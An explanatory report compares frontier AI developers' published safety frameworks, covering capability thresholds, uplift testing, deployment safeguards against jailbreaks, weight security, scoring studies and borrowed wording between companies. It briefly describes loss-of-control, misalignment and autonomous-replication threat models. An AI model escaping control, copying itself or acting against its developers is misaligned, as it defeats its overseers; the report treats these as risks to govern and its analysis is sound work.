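# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks became alike, and where they still differ

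## What a safety framework is and what it means for frameworks to converge

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier AI developer sets out which severe dangers it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. The early frameworks were voluntary, and a company could rewrite its own at any time. The European Union and California have since made part of the frameworks' content legally required.

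Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, were the first to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia are among those that followed. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023 and has compared them since. It also drafts example frameworks and offers to help companies write their own, so it is a participant as well as an observer. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which the largest developers share safety information and work out common practice. Three governments helped bring about the main pledges. The United States obtained a first set of promises from companies at the White House in 2023, and the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the 2024 Seoul summit.

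### From threat model to decision

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of safety frameworks as "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company takes measures it named beforehand. Naming them early matters because a company about to launch a product has a strong incentive to argue that the product is safe. A hypothetical company, Larkspur, and its model, Heron, can illustrate the reasoning.

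Before Heron exists, Larkspur starts with a threat model, which describes a path by which a model could lead to severe harm and states who acts, with which capability and to what effect. In a threat model for biological weapons, a small group with undergraduate science training might want to release a known pathogen. Textbooks give the group an outline, but its members can't complete the laboratory work because they lack the practical judgement. A model that supplied this judgement would remove that barrier. Google DeepMind follows the same order in version 3.0 of its framework, which was current when METR made its comparison. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make them possible.

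That smallest set becomes the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Larkspur might set its threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, uses similar wording. Companies often add a higher threshold for a second path, in which a well-funded team uses a model to design a new weapon instead of having to recruit one of the few specialists who could do it.

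How much a model "helps" someone is usually measured as uplift, the extra ability it gives them compared with what they could do without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three categories, and for novices it measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, small increases across successive models add up. If Larkspur instead compared Heron with its rivals' newest chatbots, it would be measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and many models could each add a little risk without any of them reaching the threshold.

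A threshold is a written description, so developers have to use tests as a proxy for it. Larkspur's evaluation might ask Heron questions about laboratory work and have biologists compare its answers with those of experts. It might also run an uplift trial, in which some novices plan a task with Heron's help and others without. Anthropic used such trials on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, along with a public biology benchmark and a test of how far the model could automate acquiring pathogens. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, since a determined user will try more than once. They also need a safety margin. Google DeepMind, for example, sets alert levels below the actual threshold so that it has warning before a model reaches it.

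The results are seldom clear. Suppose that novices with Heron do better than those without it, but not by enough to show whether the model has crossed the threshold. Several real developers were in roughly this position in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that some could not rule out that further testing would show a new model to be over the threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

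Larkspur does the same. Its safeguards fall into two groups, limits on use and protection against theft. For limits on use, Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from October 2024 with four layers: controls on who gets which kind of access; classifiers, smaller models that read prompts and answers as they pass and can block them; slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards; and a procedure for finding and closing jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. None of these layers helps if someone steals Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the thief can run a copy without filters. Larkspur therefore also restricts access to the weights, for instance by requiring more than one person to approve it.

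Larkspur then decides what to do with Heron based on how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. If little remains, it releases Heron. If its own testers keep getting past the classifiers, it can hold the model back or offer it only to vetted users. If merely possessing Heron is dangerous, it has to stop developing it. OpenAI uses two levels to separate the dangers of releasing a model from those of developing it. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The decision is harder when a company cannot get its safeguards ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic's first policy promised a pause in those circumstances. Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026.

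The same sequence covers dangers that arise without anyone intending harm. Two of these recur in the frameworks: loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and automated AI R&D, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. One of Anthropic's two tests for automated AI R&D is whether the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its former pace, with automation as a plausible main cause. This is a steep requirement because progress multiplies. If a normal year increases the effective scale of models 9 times, a year at double pace brings two normal years of progress and increases it 81 times.

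Testing a single model cannot settle such a question, and in November 2026 informed people gave different answers within days of one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the public version and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic's documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. A day later the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible because the first concerns one model, while the second is based on what Anthropic expects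 of future models and on its overall rate of progress.

### A short timeline

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks. Four more join later.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI issues version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.
- During 2025: The European Union publishes a Code of Practice to help companies comply with its AI Act. By December METR is quoting the code and California's new law, SB 53, next to the companies' own texts.
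- 24 February 2026: Anthropic (2026) releases version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. It now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI (2026) publishes a compliance framework, a second document that sets its practices against the new legal requirements. The voluntary Preparedness Framework stays in force beside it.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in preparation. The notice is OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
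- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a voluntary one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, among them outside evaluators and independent board oversight.
- 10 November 2026: Anthropic declares its automated AI R&D threshold met.
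- 30 November 2026: Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.

### Three kinds of convergence

Frameworks can become alike in their structure, their threat models, and how strict their requirements are. Evidence about one of these does not show whether frameworks have converged in the other two.

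Convergence in structure is the easiest kind to check, because it only requires reading the frameworks. In its comparison, METR looks for capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting, arrangements for oversight, and a procedure for revising the document. But a company can include all of these and still commit to very little under each heading.

Frameworks that share much of their structure can still have different threat models. The dangers METR found most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI R&D. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, has several of the usual parts, including deployment safeguards, protection of weights and oversight, but the harms it lists are malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Google DeepMind's framework goes beyond the dangers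 METR found most often by also covering harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Convergence in strictness is harder to see. Suppose that a second invented company, Quill, had trained Heron. Quill's framework has the same sections as Larkspur's and the same biological danger at the top, but it counts only uplift beyond what rivals' models already give. With the same trial results that led Larkspur to build classifiers, Quill could release the model that week. Real frameworks are difficult to rank by strictness because they depend so much on words such as "significant" and "meaningful". Bengio and colleagues note that developers, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Frameworks can also become equally strict by moving towards the most careful company's standard or the least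 careful one's.

Companies with similar frameworks may not behave similarly, either. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, and its new policy lengthened the interval to six months. The lapses look small, but the public knows of them only because Anthropic published them. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standard audit. If a company has disclosed no lapses, it may have followed its framework fully, or it may not have checked for any. A company can also do more than its framework requires. In April 2026 Anthropic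 clarified that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not demand it.

Some of the convergence was intended. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had hoped to give other companies an example to draw on. Its chief executive still defends that strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that good practice spreads because companies compete for staff and customers who care about it, though his main evidence is his own experience of recruiting. In its current policy, Anthropic also reasons that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Under a standard that binds everyone, developers would not fall behind by being careful.

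The argument against convergence is that companies can end up with the same gap in their threat models. Larkspur's tests look for a novice who asks for help, so Heron can pass every test and still cause harm by a path that Larkspur never described. If only Larkspur has missed that path, a rival with a different list of threats might notice it first. If a dozen companies have adopted the same list, their separate evaluations will all miss it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent protections fail together from one shared cause. The question about convergence is therefore when common standards make the world safer and when they cause every company to miss the same risks.

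## How similar the published frameworks are

The published frameworks have similar outlines, but the commitments in them differ much more. Some researchers list the parts a framework can have and count how many companies include each one, which makes the frameworks look very similar. Others score each company's commitments against a fixed standard. Those scores vary widely, even among companies whose frameworks have all the same parts, but they also show a few gaps that almost every company shares.

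### Shared parts

METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and described what their policies had in common. In December 2025, METR looked for those nine shared elements in twelve frameworks. Three of the twelve came from less familiar companies: Naver, a South Korean internet company; G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates; and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models.

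| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Arrangements for oversight | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
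| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

That makes 89 matches out of a possible 108. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because METR drew its list from the three earliest frameworks, and the companies that wrote them were bound to match it closely.

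The elements that appear in all twelve frameworks are among the easiest to include. For example, METR counts a framework as covering oversight if the company intends to set up some mechanism, even if none exists yet. The elements that some frameworks lack are mostly those that could slow a company down or keep it from launching a product, such as thorough testing and conditions for stopping.

Other comparisons also found a common outline. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), from the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), collects what companies, governments and researchers then thought a good framework should contain. It groups these practices into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Because the paper is as much a guide to writing a framework as a survey, it is better evidence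 of what people recommended than of what companies had adopted.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, compares frameworks with wider standards for managing risk. According to the summary in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the Oxford paper found that frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology and in how specific they are. The frameworks make little reference to existing research on risk management.

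All these comparisons leave out companies that have not published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The similarities among the twelve therefore apply only to companies that were willing to write a framework, and the industry as a whole is less uniform.

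### Shared dangers

METR also recorded which threat models each framework covers. The table below groups its entries under the three most common.

| Company | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI R&D | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | radiological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; misalignment |
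| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | radiological and nuclear weapons; other advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Magic | yes | yes | yes | autonomous replication |
| Meta | yes | yes | | |
| G42 | yes | yes | | |
| xAI | yes | yes | | radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control |
| Nvidia | yes | yes | | radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
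| Naver | yes | | | loss of control |
| Cohere | | | | malware; child sexual exploitation; discriminatory outputs; insecure code |

Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and autonomous replication means a model copying itself across servers and keeping itself running.

Eleven companies cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's concern with malware counts. Only six cover automated AI R&D, while Naver and xAI instead list loss of control, which overlaps with it. So the industry broadly agrees about two ways people could misuse a model, but much less about what a model might do on its own or how fast AI could improve itself.

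Companies that name the same danger may prepare for it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that frameworks vary in how they define levels of risk, how often companies run evaluations, and how much margin they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold. Some companies also plan stronger last-resort measures than others, such as deleting a model's weights instead of only pausing its development.

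### Different commitments under the same headings

The most detailed scoring of frameworks comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention a practice, 50% if it covers the practice moderately but with important gaps, and 100% if there is little room for improvement. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency.

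The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored 50% or more in any area.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks, using 37 indicators. Seven experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, though not every expert graded every subject, and each could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute used SaferAI's four areas for the framework grades and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the two assessments are only partly independent.

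| Company | METR elements, of nine | SaferAI score | Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | not graded |
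| Naver | 5 | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | not graded |

Counting headings overstates how much the frameworks agree. Six companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, have all nine elements in METR's count, but Anthropic's score is almost twice Microsoft's. METR found something about the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine frameworks, but seven companies scored 10% or less when Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule. At least four of METR's nine frameworks therefore include little about how often the company will test. METR found oversight arrangements in all twelve frameworks, yet nine companies scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk and seven scored 0% for internal audit.

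Reading a framework also takes judgement. METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for its policy on pausing development, a joint top score. They still thought the wording was heavily hedged, since xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

The totals are also an imperfect measure of similarity. They measure how far each framework falls short of an ideal, and two frameworks can fall equally short in different areas. xAI and Nvidia both scored 16%, but xAI did better on identifying and analysing risks, while Nvidia did better on reducing them and on governance.

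The peer ceiling, as Stelling and colleagues call it, is a better guide to how much the frameworks differ. It combines the highest score that any company earned on each criterion, as if one company had adopted the best practices of all its peers. That company would score 51%, which is 17 points above Anthropic. If one company already had the best practice on every criterion, its score would equal the ceiling, so the gap means that different companies have the best practices on different criteria. For instance, G42 scored 90% for a management committee on AI risk, and Meta was the only other company to score above zero. Amazon had the most detailed security measures, at 74%.

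The true ceiling must be somewhat higher than 51%, which is the average of the ceilings in the four areas. The published ceiling for analysing risks is 28%, the same as OpenAI's score, but other companies beat OpenAI on some criteria in that area, so the ceiling there should be higher.

On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, which the study treats as the leaders in capability. The leaders could therefore borrow from smaller rivals. But a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a great deal, because it is unlikely to have to act on the promise soon. G42's high ranking also calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses.

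### Gaps that almost every framework shares

The frameworks are most alike in some of the things they leave out. On identifying previously unknown risks, eight companies scored 0% and the other four scored 10%. To do better, a company would need a regular way of looking for risks beyond those it already lists. Published methods include reviews of new research and open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed set of dangers in mind. OpenAI once committed, in an early version of its framework, to keep looking for new categories of risk and adding them, and wrote that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Of the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, Meta's came closest, with periodic exercises on new threats and a statement that the company might add entirely new kinds of risk.

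Most companies also don't explain why they leave a danger off their list. Cohere is an exception, saying it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and risks from autonomous models, because research on them is still too immature.

Risk tolerances are weak as well, with Meta scoring highest at 22%. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, and in other dangerous industries it combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. Larkspur, for example, could say that it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models contribute to a disaster killing a thousand people. Outsiders could then argue that the number was too high, or that Larkspur's safeguards did not keep the risk below it. No real company gives such a figure. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars,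 but does not say what probability of such a harm would be acceptable.

Companies have the fewest concrete measures for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues scored them on evidence that a model is safe even if its other safeguards are not enough, for instance because the model is unable to act against its developers. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching the problem. These statements may accurately reflect the state of the science, since nobody has a dependable method to put in a framework, but they leave outsiders unable to judge how prepared a company is.

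These low scores depend partly on the choice of criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop the practices that the criteria describe. Different criteria or weights would change the totals, but they would do little to change the finding about unknown risks, because every company scored 10% or less on that criterion alone.

Some of these weaknesses remained in mid-2026. The experts who graded frameworks for the Future of Life Institute found that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds and that independent oversight was weak. At OpenAI, for example, leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety.

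### Changes since the studies

METR and SaferAI both assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. METR used version 2 of OpenAI's, which is still in force. METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's 34% applies to a version that is no longer in force. SaferAI left out the compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 because it considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

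The Future of Life Institute's evidence is newer, but it also predates the current version of Anthropic's framework, 3.4. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It credited Meta with provisions on loss of control, a danger that METR's entry for the company does not list.

Two companies revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in both had become vaguer. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of its threshold for automated AI R&D, while version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google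 DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The companies may have simplified the documents without changing what they do, but outsiders can't tell without a published explanation.

Grades for frameworks also moved apart during this period. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each. By summer 2026, Anthropic had risen to B-, OpenAI had stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind had fallen to C. These changes are small and the grading panel had gained a member, so they are weak evidence that the frameworks themselves had diverged.

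Anthropic's rise shows how much a single grade can leave out. The panel judged its framework the most detailed, with clear definitions, levels of risk and outside review. But one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges.

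### What documents can show about conduct

A company can score well even if its process is poor. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes particular practices, so a company that clearly defines a threshold earns credit even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Companies may also break their promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

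A published framework can also leave out safety practices that a company has used. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 research, but the practice did not appear in the framework that SaferAI assessed. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for such research papers because they could not tell whether a company still followed the practices described.

The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta described its threat models and its monitoring of released models in more detail. AI Lab Watch, an independent project that also considers research and other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both rankings could be right, since the SaferAI study is the better guide to what Meta has put in writing and AI Lab Watch is the better guide to its wider record.

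The Future of Life Institute's index partly compares companies' promises with their practice, because it grades their testing separately from their frameworks. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run uplift trials, the most direct test of how much a model helps novices, on the flagship models it examined. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

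Most of this evidence still comes from the companies. Five of the nine answered the institute's survey, and the institute had to assume their answers were true. An auditor with access to internal records could tell whether a company does more or less than it writes down, but Stelling and colleagues found that few companies had firmly committed to outside audits. Even Anthropic's planned review, roughly once a year, covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had reduced the risk.

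## How companies copy from one another's frameworks

The first three frameworks all follow the same proposal. Companies that published theirs later have taken structure, vocabulary and sometimes whole sentences from earlier documents. They acknowledge some of this borrowing in footnotes and credits, and a line-by-line comparison shows more.

### The first template

The proposal came from METR, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five things a good policy should cover:

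- **Limits:** which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to go on building more capable models.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the company needs to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** how it will catch early warning signs.
- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if its safeguards fall behind.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that it keeps its promises.

METR offered sample wording for each part of a policy and hoped that more than one developer would adopt a policy within a few months, so it wanted companies to copy from it. Its two worked examples were autonomous replication and help with biological weapons.

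Anthropic's first policy drew on METR's work, even though METR posted this on 26 September 2023, a week after the policy took effect. In the policy, Anthropic credited the framework that METR and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and thanked METR for "substantial advice and collaboration". Publication dates alone can therefore mislead readers about who influenced whom.

Anthropic turned METR's limits into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It also separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one, since someone could steal the model or it could escape during internal use.

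OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later and kept that split. OpenAI wrote of "possession of a frontier model" where Anthropic had written of "merely possessing a powerful AI model", and it kept the terms "active use" and "containment measures". The framework recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" but did not name Anthropic. Its main change was to rate each danger separately, from low to critical, whereas Anthropic had given the whole model one level.

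Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) credited "the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling", using the British government's name for the idea. The framework renamed the thresholds Critical Capability Levels and used "security mitigations" for what Anthropic had called containment.

| | METR's proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
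| Date | 26 September 2023 | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 17 May 2024 |
| Thresholds | Limits | AI Safety Levels | Low, medium, high and critical risk | Critical Capability Levels |
| Safeguards | Protections | Containment and deployment measures | Containment measures and deployment mitigations | Security and deployment mitigations |
| Dangers | Biological weapons and autonomous replication, as examples | CBRN, cyberattacks, autonomous replication | CBRN, cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, AI research |
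| When to test | Regularly | Every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | Every 2-fold increase | Every 6-fold increase, and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium risk, no further development above high | Hold release or development, or add other measures such as more precise tests |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scheduled their tests by effective compute, but each chose a different interval. Effective compute is the computing power a model would have taken to train without improvements in training methods. On the way to a model with 64 times the effective compute of its predecessor, Anthropic would test three times, OpenAI about six times and Google DeepMind twice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also left a margin below the real threshold, which both called a "safety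 buffer".

Anthropic has since moved away from its own template. Version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, has the notes on safety levels in an appendix, and the main text covers a safety roadmap, risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind still builds its framework mainly around Critical Capability Levels.

### Borrowed wording in 2026

Google DeepMind is the most open about its sources. A footnote in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) lists documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the British government, but does not show which ideas came from which source. OpenAI's compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026), credits METR's original proposal and "industry best practices".

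The most extensive borrowing is in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. It combines wording from Google, OpenAI and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| Subject | xAI's wording | Earlier wording | Earlier document |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN risk | "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a chemical" | "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a chemical" | Google, April 2026 |
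| Manipulation risk | "high manipulative capabilities potentially being misused" | "high manipulative capabilities potentially being misused" | Google, April 2026 |
| Status of the framework | "current understanding and approach of how severe frontier AI risks may be anticipated" | "current understanding and approach of how severe frontier AI risks may be anticipated" | Google, April 2026 |
| Remaining risk | "takes account of the scale and probability of harm" | "takes account of the scale and probability of harm" | OpenAI, May 2026 |
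| Final judgement | "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" | "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | OpenAI, May 2026 |
| Whether to go ahead | "will only proceed with the development, the making available on the market" | "will only proceed with the development, the making available on the market" | European Commission, July 2025 |

These phrases come from longer matches. xAI's definition of manipulation risk repeats all 20 words of Google's. Its passage on residual risk, the risk left once safeguards are in place, matches OpenAI's for 53 words in a row. "Understanding and approach of how" is also awkward English that two writers are unlikely to have produced independently.

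The direction of copying is fairly clear for the CBRN definition, because Google DeepMind was already using the same construction for biological attacks in May 2024, nine months before the earliest xAI version that the SaferAI study compared. The only evidence of direction for the passage on residual risk is that OpenAI published it 33 days before xAI's framework took effect.

In the borrowed passage, xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but its framework mentions risk tiers nowhere else and never defines them, so readers can't tell what a model would have to be able to do to reach any tier. In OpenAI's framework, the sentence refers to tables with three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control. OpenAI's second CBRN tier, for example, is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. xAI may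 define its tiers in a document it has not published, since the code has companies give EU regulators an unredacted framework.

xAI also left out some of the more demanding parts of the passages it adapted:

- OpenAI lists expert consultations and "resource-intensive third party evaluations" among its extra evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold. xAI keeps only expert red-teaming.
- OpenAI gives an example of caution, in which it treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. xAI has no equivalent.
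- Where a risk is unacceptable, the code has companies withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. xAI introduces its own list of responses with "may" instead of "will", and the list includes limiting features to certain users but not recall.

The leading companies share wording too. Google and OpenAI both write that they "test the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling". Both also describe their work on harmful manipulation as exploratory and "subject to further research". Google applies that caveat to a threshold that it then defines. OpenAI applies it to "this risk tier" but defines no tier for manipulation, which is a smaller version of the gap in xAI's document.

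Meta's borrowing is limited to names. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a rewrite of the company's Frontier AI Framework. The new document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has a title similar to that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Meta also promises "preparedness reports", which resembles the name of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a "model spec", OpenAI's name for its description of how its models should behave. Three labels are much weaker evidence of copying than 53 matching words, and Meta could have taken "model spec" from the code, which uses the term "model specification". Meta also kept its own structure, which starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the capabilities that could cause them.

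### Copying, common sources and independent agreement

A shared list of dangers is weak evidence that companies copied one another's frameworks. If several companies separately asked how an AI model could kill thousands of people, most would probably list biological weapons. The early frameworks also show some independent judgement, since only OpenAI had a separate category for persuasion, and Google DeepMind had one for AI research.

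Identical wording is much harder to explain by independent agreement, but it could come from a common source, such as the code or METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR based the draft mainly on the code and released it into the public domain.

A common source explains part of xAI's text. xAI lists the code's five steps for analysing a risk in the same order, and its examples of evaluations follow the code's list down to "proxy evaluations for classified materials". xAI, OpenAI and METR's example all define loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI and xAI could both have taken that phrase from the code or from METR without looking at each other's work.

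The common source does not explain the manipulation definition. A footnote in xAI's framework credits the code for its terminology, but xAI combined the code's label with Google's definition. The code, as METR quotes it, defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The 53-word passage is not in METR's example either, but METR does mention the "scale and probability of harm" and "appropriate safety margins", so OpenAI may have built its passage partly from those phrases.

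The simplest explanation for these two passages is that xAI copied them from Google and OpenAI. A shared adviser or an unpublished draft could also explain them, but even then the companies would not have arrived at the wording independently. This matters when counting how many companies agree on a danger, because if xAI took its definition of manipulation from Google, the two frameworks do not contain two separate judgements about what manipulation is. However, the evidence for copying on this scale concerns only one company and does not show that every framework was written this way.

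### Why companies copy

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that imitation, outside pressure and professional norms make organisations in the same field more alike, and that this can happen even when it does not make them work better.

An organisation is most likely to imitate others when it does not know which methods work, because copying a respected rival takes less effort than finding out and is easier to defend if things go wrong. AI developers face this uncertainty when they write safety frameworks. METR warned in 2023 that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and Google still writes in 2026 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The shared caveats about manipulation also fit this pattern, since Google and OpenAI both describe that research as being at an early stage.

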